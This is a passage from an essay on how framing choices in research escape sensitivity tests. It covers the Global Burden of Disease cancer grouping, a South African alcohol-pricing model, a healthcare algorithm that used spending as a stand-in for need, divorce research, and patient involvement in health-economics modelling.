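2. Framing choices determine which options the study compares, and for which outcomes, groups and period.
3. The test holds all of these fixed, so it never tries a different framing choice.
4. A different framing choice can change a decision more than anything the test does try.
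5. A report can therefore pass the test while leaving out the choice that mattered most.

In the test's formula U(d, v), researchers can vary the reader's values v freely, but the option d must come from the study's list, and values affect the result only through outcomes the study measured. If the study collected data only on livers, a reader who cares a great deal about fertility gets the same result as one who doesn't care about it at all.

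Researchers run such tests within a fixed question. Liu and colleagues, for example, had AI agents look for weak points in cancer studies and told them to pick alternatives "addressing the same research question". The effect of this restriction varies by study, and some framing choices are much harder to undo than others.

### Cancer in the ranking

Cancer is missing from the top 15 of the Global Burden of Disease ranking for 2016 because the researchers listed it by site. People lost 213.2 million healthy years to all cancers combined, more than to the disease ranked first. The usual way to test the ranking is to change how much a year with a disability, or a year in old age, counts and see whether the listed diseases swap places. This test keeps the same list of diseases, so it would not show how listing cancer by site affects the ranking.

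Schroeder thinks the decision to split up cancer probably affected where millions or billions of dollars of health funding went. The researchers described the classification in their methods section, with a sentence of explanation, and the data were online. But a minister who read only the ranking would have had no reason to check how cancer had been classified.

Readers who notice the choice can undo it by adding the cancers together. But putting cancer at the top is as much a framing choice as leaving it off the list, because other groupings give other rankings. If all cancers count as one disease, a cardiologist can ask why heart disease and stroke count as two. Together they account for 291.0 million lost healthy years, which puts them back above cancer. Chest infections, diarrhoeal diseases, HIV and malaria add up to 274.8 million, so infections would also rank above cancer if they were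 grouped.

### An average for the poorest fifth

In 2021 Gibbs and colleagues published a model of a minimum price for alcohol in South Africa, comparing 5, 10 and 15 rand per standard drink. They estimated that at 10 rand people would drink 4.4 per cent less but spend 18 per cent more on alcohol, and that there would be 20,585 fewer deaths over 20 years. They tested some of their assumptions, including that home brewing would replace 30 per cent of the lost drinking, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent.

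They also sorted drinkers into fifths by wealth. Winsberg points out that a model with five wealth groups can't show money moving between the poorest tenth of the population and the next-poorest tenth. Suppose the minimum price costs people in the poorest tenth 90 rand a month on average, while those in the next tenth cut down on drinking and save 30. The model would report an average loss of 30 rand for the poorest fifth. A minister might accept a loss of 30 rand to save thousands of lives, but might refuse to take 90 from the country's poorest people, or might insist on compensating them.

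Changing the assumption about home brewing would not reveal this. Regrouping the drinkers would probably change the number of deaths very little, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that the number of groups doesn't matter. Winsberg adds that people may prefer either grouping because of their values. Someone horrified by making the poorest poorer will want tenths, while someone who cares mainly about saving lives may prefer fifths, because figures on the poorest tenth could distract people from a good policy.

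The list of options is also a framing choice. The model compares three minimum prices, but a government could also tax alcohol, restrict opening hours or advertising, or pay for treatment. Winsberg notes that endorsing the model's results may make governments less likely to study these alternatives. The model's results don't address one difference between a tax and a minimum price: a tax would bring some of the extra spending to the treasury, which could return it to poor households, while a minimum price leaves it with the sellers.

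### A stand-in for need

The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 disadvantaged Black patients by using past healthcare spending as its measure of need.

Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one received $9,000 worth of care last year and the other could afford only $6,000. A system that predicts spending perfectly will put the richer patient first, with zero measured error. The designers could try other formulas and inputs, or compare error rates for Black and white patients, but all of these tests would still measure error against spending. Discovering the bias requires separate data on how ill the patients are.

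Samir Passi and Solon Barocas use the term "problem formulation" for turning a vague goal into a problem that a computer can solve. An employer who wants software to find good job applicants has to decide what "good" means. Sales figures are easy to measure but don't reflect teamwork. Managers can consider teamwork, but their opinions may be prejudiced. Similarly, a hospital that switched from using spending to using records of illness to measure patients' needs might treat Black patients more fairly but make more errors overall if those records were incomplete.

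Designers have to write such a choice down before the software can run, and they can usually explain why they made it, so it is easier to uncover than most framing choices. An account of the designers' motives is more useful for uncovering it than a long series of tests, though the account may not predict whom the system will harm.

### What divorce researchers could find

In 2004 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson examined research on divorce, where the way researchers frame a question can make them miss part of the answer. Researchers who regard lifelong marriage as the ideal tend to ask whether divorce harms children and parents. They compare divorced and married families on measures such as sickness, poverty and children's behaviour problems. Because unhappy marriages also do harm, Anderson likens this to judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them.

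Abigail Stewart and four colleagues further objected, in their 1997 book *Separating Together*, that researchers who look for harm are less likely to find benefits. Stewart's team treated divorce as both a loss and an "opportunity for personal growth". They followed families over time and asked people how they felt about the changes. Seventy per cent of the women judged that their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had less money than before but were pleased to control it themselves.

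Suppose a study of divorce measured only sickness, poverty and behaviour problems. Analysts testing it could give these outcomes any weights, and some weights might make divorce look harmless. But no set of weights could reveal personal growth, because the study hadn't measured it.

The 70 per cent figure doesn't prove that divorce improves people. Personalities change anyway, and someone who has left a marriage has a motive to believe that leaving was right. But a woman deciding whether to leave would want to know how others felt about it afterwards, and she could not learn that from a study of harm alone.

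Stewart's team also found that divorced mothers who worked full time were better adjusted than those who didn't, a result the team welcomed as feminists. Because they had just looked more closely at an unwelcome finding about fathers' visits, they thought they should do the same with this one. They found that mothers who had worked before the divorce did much better if they carried on, but mothers who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job. A mother from the second group who took a job because of the average result would have made the wrong choice. Unlike with personal growth, the researchers already had the data and only had to divide the mothers into groups.

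Anderson thinks research on harm can be legitimate. Every study shows some aspects of its subject and not others. Researchers who think of cancer as a genetic disease, for example, will learn little about diet. Anderson condemns only studies that researchers have rigged, knowingly or not, to confirm their hypothesis. A study of harm may be free of this fault and still be less fruitful, in Anderson's term, than one that could find evidence for several sides of a controversy. Sensitivity analysis is a poor way to detect this one-sidedness because it identifies fragile results, and a one-sided study's results may be robust.

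### Varying the frame as well

Defenders of the test can reply that it need not hold the question fixed. Let a frame F be the options, outcomes, groups and period that a study covers. Let d\*(v, F) be the best option for someone with values v, according to a study that uses F. A study's own frame F₀ is then decision-relevant if d\*(v, F) differs from d\*(v, F₀) for some other reasonable frame F. Researchers would try different frames just as they try different discount rates.

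This wider test has to compare decisions rather than conclusions. "Heart disease takes more healthy years than any single cancer" and "all cancers combined take more healthy years than heart disease" are both true, so a test of conclusion-relevance can't settle whether the choice between them matters. But a health ministry can work out what it should fund under each ranking and check whether the answers differ.

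Schroeder in effect applies the wider test to the ranking by defending the published list as the one that suits a ministry choosing among screening programmes. The researchers gave a similar reason: they had picked causes with possible "programmatic or public-health significance". But Schroeder accepts that another grouping could be even better, such as one that put all smoking-related cancers together. A ministry considering a tobacco tax would want the figure for that group. Listing cancers by site therefore passes the test for the screening decision but may fail it for the tax decision, and nobody can include the tax decision in the test without first thinking of it.

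A ranking can also influence whether people think of the tax at all. Schroeder discusses presentations that affect which decisions policy-makers consider, for instance by making a problem look economic rather than environmental, and admits to not knowing how the framework should handle them. This is a serious gap in the reply, because the wider test assesses a frame by the decisions people face, and in these cases the frame has helped determine those decisions.

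In the other examples, the reply works only as well as the available data allow.

| Study | Framing choice | What it takes to try an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Disease ranking | Listing cancers by site | Adding up published figures |
| Alcohol prices | Grouping drinkers by fifths of wealth | Regrouping the original data, with about half as many people in each wealth group |
| Patients' needs | Measuring need by spending | Obtaining separate records of illness |
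| Divorce | Asking only about harm | Interviewing people again, or interviewing new people |

Researchers can consider whether data would matter even when the data don't exist. Suppose chemicals similar to the one in the town's water have damaged the fertility of rats at 5 milligrams per kilogram, a tenth of the dose that left the livers unharmed. If this chemical does the same, a safety factor of 100 would give a limit below 0.05 milligrams instead of 0.5, and a town at 0.2 would be well over it. The toxicologists don't know whether it does, but without any new experiments they can write two sentences saying that they did not examine fertility and why fertility damage could change the council's decision.

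Analysts can't work out switching values for an option that nobody has thought of. Adding an option to a list never makes the best choice worse, so the only possible loss from omitting one is a missed improvement. The size of that improvement is unknown until someone describes the option and estimates its effects. The health ministry's analysts could work out every switching value for Programmes A and B without learning that a third programme would have been better than both.

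A study also has too many possible frames to try them all. If its options, outcomes, groups and period could each take just three forms, there would be 81 frames. AI agents can rerun analyses with little effort, but many of these frames would require a new study.

### Stating the frame every time

A simpler remedy is to exempt framing choices from the test and always disclose them. Every report would state its question, the options it compared, the outcomes it measured, and the groups and period it covered. The toxicologists could write, "We asked what daily dose damages the livers of one strain of rat over two years. We did not examine fertility or effects on offspring." The alcohol modellers could write that they compared three minimum prices, but not taxes or advertising limits, and estimated effects over 20 years for each wealth quintile.

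Describing the frame takes only a few lines, so requiring it doesn't bring back the problem of endless disclosure. A list of everything outside the frame could go on forever, but the statement has to name some omissions. An expert who reads that a study covered livers will immediately think of fertility, but a resident may not. The authors have to choose which omissions to name. They could include an outcome or option if similar studies usually cover it or if people who will live with the decision have asked about it. This rule will miss omissions that are common in similar studies and that none of those people have asked about. Even then, the rest of the statement is useful, because a fertility specialist who reads the report ten years later can see that the toxicologists didn't study fertility.

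The statement also has to be where readers will see it. The disease researchers had explained their classification in the methods section, but few ministers read methods sections. They could have noted under the ranking that it listed cancers by site and that together the cancers caused the loss of 213.2 million healthy years.

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) ask for more than this in *Rigor in AI*. They warn that AI researchers rely on undisclosed normative assumptions about problem statements, and that treating contested assumptions as neutral is particularly misleading. One of their examples is research on AI "personas" that stand in for human participants in studies. This work reflects a belief in efficiency and scale, which may conflict with the values of the fields it is supposed to help, such as including people and letting them represent themselves. Better models and more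 benchmark tests won't resolve that conflict, because it concerns whether to replace the participants at all.

Olteanu and colleagues also discuss attempts to predict people's character or politics from photographs of their faces. Even when the statistics are careful, such studies rest on the long-discredited idea that a person's looks reveal their character. Stating this assumption gives critics a specific claim to challenge, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

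The paper supports its position with examples, so it doesn't establish how common undisclosed assumptions are. Its remedy is also much broader than a statement of the frame. Researchers would disclose the background knowledge behind their choice of problem and the disciplinary, organisational and personal norms that influenced them. A study has only a few outcomes and groups, but a list of personal beliefs has no obvious end. This remedy therefore brings back endless disclosure unless someone decides which beliefs are worth mentioning.

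### Involving people early

A published statement of the frame comes too late for anyone to change it. Harvard and Winsberg's *‘Managing values’ in health economics modelling* (2024) discusses a Canadian asthma model used to study whether air filters are worth their cost. By choosing filters, the modellers directed attention away from other ways of reducing asthma, such as encouraging breastfeeding or cutting unnecessary antibiotics. They also treated filters as an acceptable response to worsening air. People who want governments to tackle the causes of climate change might object to that, however well the filters work.

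Many researchers recommend involving patients and the public in such choices. The case for involving them early is strong, since *Social, ethical, and other value judgments in health economics modelling* found that social values inform early modelling decisions. But modellers have had little guidance. Gibbs and colleagues, who had built a public health model with stakeholders, "found little practical advice" on how to do it (quoted in Harvard and Winsberg 2023).

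*The 'Values in Modelling' Framework for Patient and Public Involvement* (Harvard, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the framework on the asthma model. The group invited to take part consisted of four people with asthma and a government expert on air quality, who changed jobs and left early. The framework requires the group to discuss the possible harms and benefits of both the treatment and the modelling project. When the group is unsure about a choice, it must also ask whether it is unsure of the correct value or of the right question.

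The patients improved the choice of outcome. The modellers had planned to measure how smoke affects asthma by counting prescriptions for salbutamol, a drug that people with asthma inhale to relieve symptoms. The patients objected that inhalers last a long time, that people often have spares, and that families share them, so someone could suffer through weeks of smoke without collecting a prescription. The team agreed to use a direct test of asthma symptoms instead. It is unclear whether the model was changed, because the published list of inputs still cites the prescription study for this effect.

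The patients also persuaded the modellers to vary the delay between a rise in smoke and a visit to the emergency department, which the modellers had been inclined to treat as a single figure. One patient went quickly when an attack was sudden, while most tried other treatments for two or three days before going. After consulting a doctor, the group settled on a range of one to three days. Two of the patients said they weren't qualified to make a more technical choice about which studies to use for new cases of asthma.

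The patients took part in five decisions, which Harvard and colleagues describe as a very small share of the total. All five concerned how to model smoke and its effects, after the topic of air filters had been settled. The discount rate was not open to discussion because official guidelines cover it. The framework gives priority to decisions that are uncertain, likely to affect the results or likely to cause disagreement, much as a test of decision-relevance would. Harvard and colleagues accept this limit because involving everyone in every decision would probably take more resources than the benefits justified. Public involvement therefore needs its own way of selecting decisions, and in this project the modellers made the selection.

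Holding the discussion earlier would improve the framing more than having it cover more decisions. A group that met before anyone had chosen air filters could have compared them with a few other measures without learning anything about modelling. Whoever chose the group's members would still have a lot of influence. Four people with asthma can explain how they use their inhalers, but they can't represent taxpayers or people with other diseases who might also want the money.

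### Asking for rival questions

Stewart's team asked a different question about divorce because its members had different values from the traditionalists. Mills (2006), in *Comments on Anderson*, reads Anderson as making the bold claim that value-guided research should be encouraged, and the divorce case shows why that view is attractive. People who disagree with the researchers are well placed to notice what a study's question leaves out. Before collecting data, researchers could describe the frame to a few such people and ask what they would study instead. The toxicologists might write to a midwife, a union official at the chemical plant and someone from the manufacturer.

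AI systems could propose rival questions too. The agents that reran the cancer studies had instructions to keep the question fixed, but researchers could instruct other agents to change it. A system could suggest hundreds of questions within minutes without finding the data to answer them. It would probably be good at suggesting outcomes that other fields measure routinely, such as fertility, but it might be worse at finding questions that hardly anyone asks, since it has learned mostly from what people have written. Publishing all its suggestions would bring back the endless list, and asking the same system to pick the important ones would rely on assumptions of its own that nobody has disclosed.

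Anderson's idea of fruitfulness suggests a way to shorten the list. For each side in a dispute, researchers can ask what result of their study could have supported it. If there is none, they should say so and name a rival question that could have produced one. They can do this before they collect data, and it would have worked in all four cases. A ranking by site could not have shown that cancer as a whole comes first. A model with five wealth groups could not have revealed a loss confined to the poorest tenth. A score for predicting spending could not have shown that the system neglected sick patients with small bills, and a questionnaire about harm could not have detected personal growth.

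This check depends on knowing what the sides are. In the town, some people want the council to filter the water and others think that would waste money. A study of livers could have supported either group. If nobody has yet raised fertility, the toxicologists will conclude that their question was fair to everyone, even though it left out fertility.
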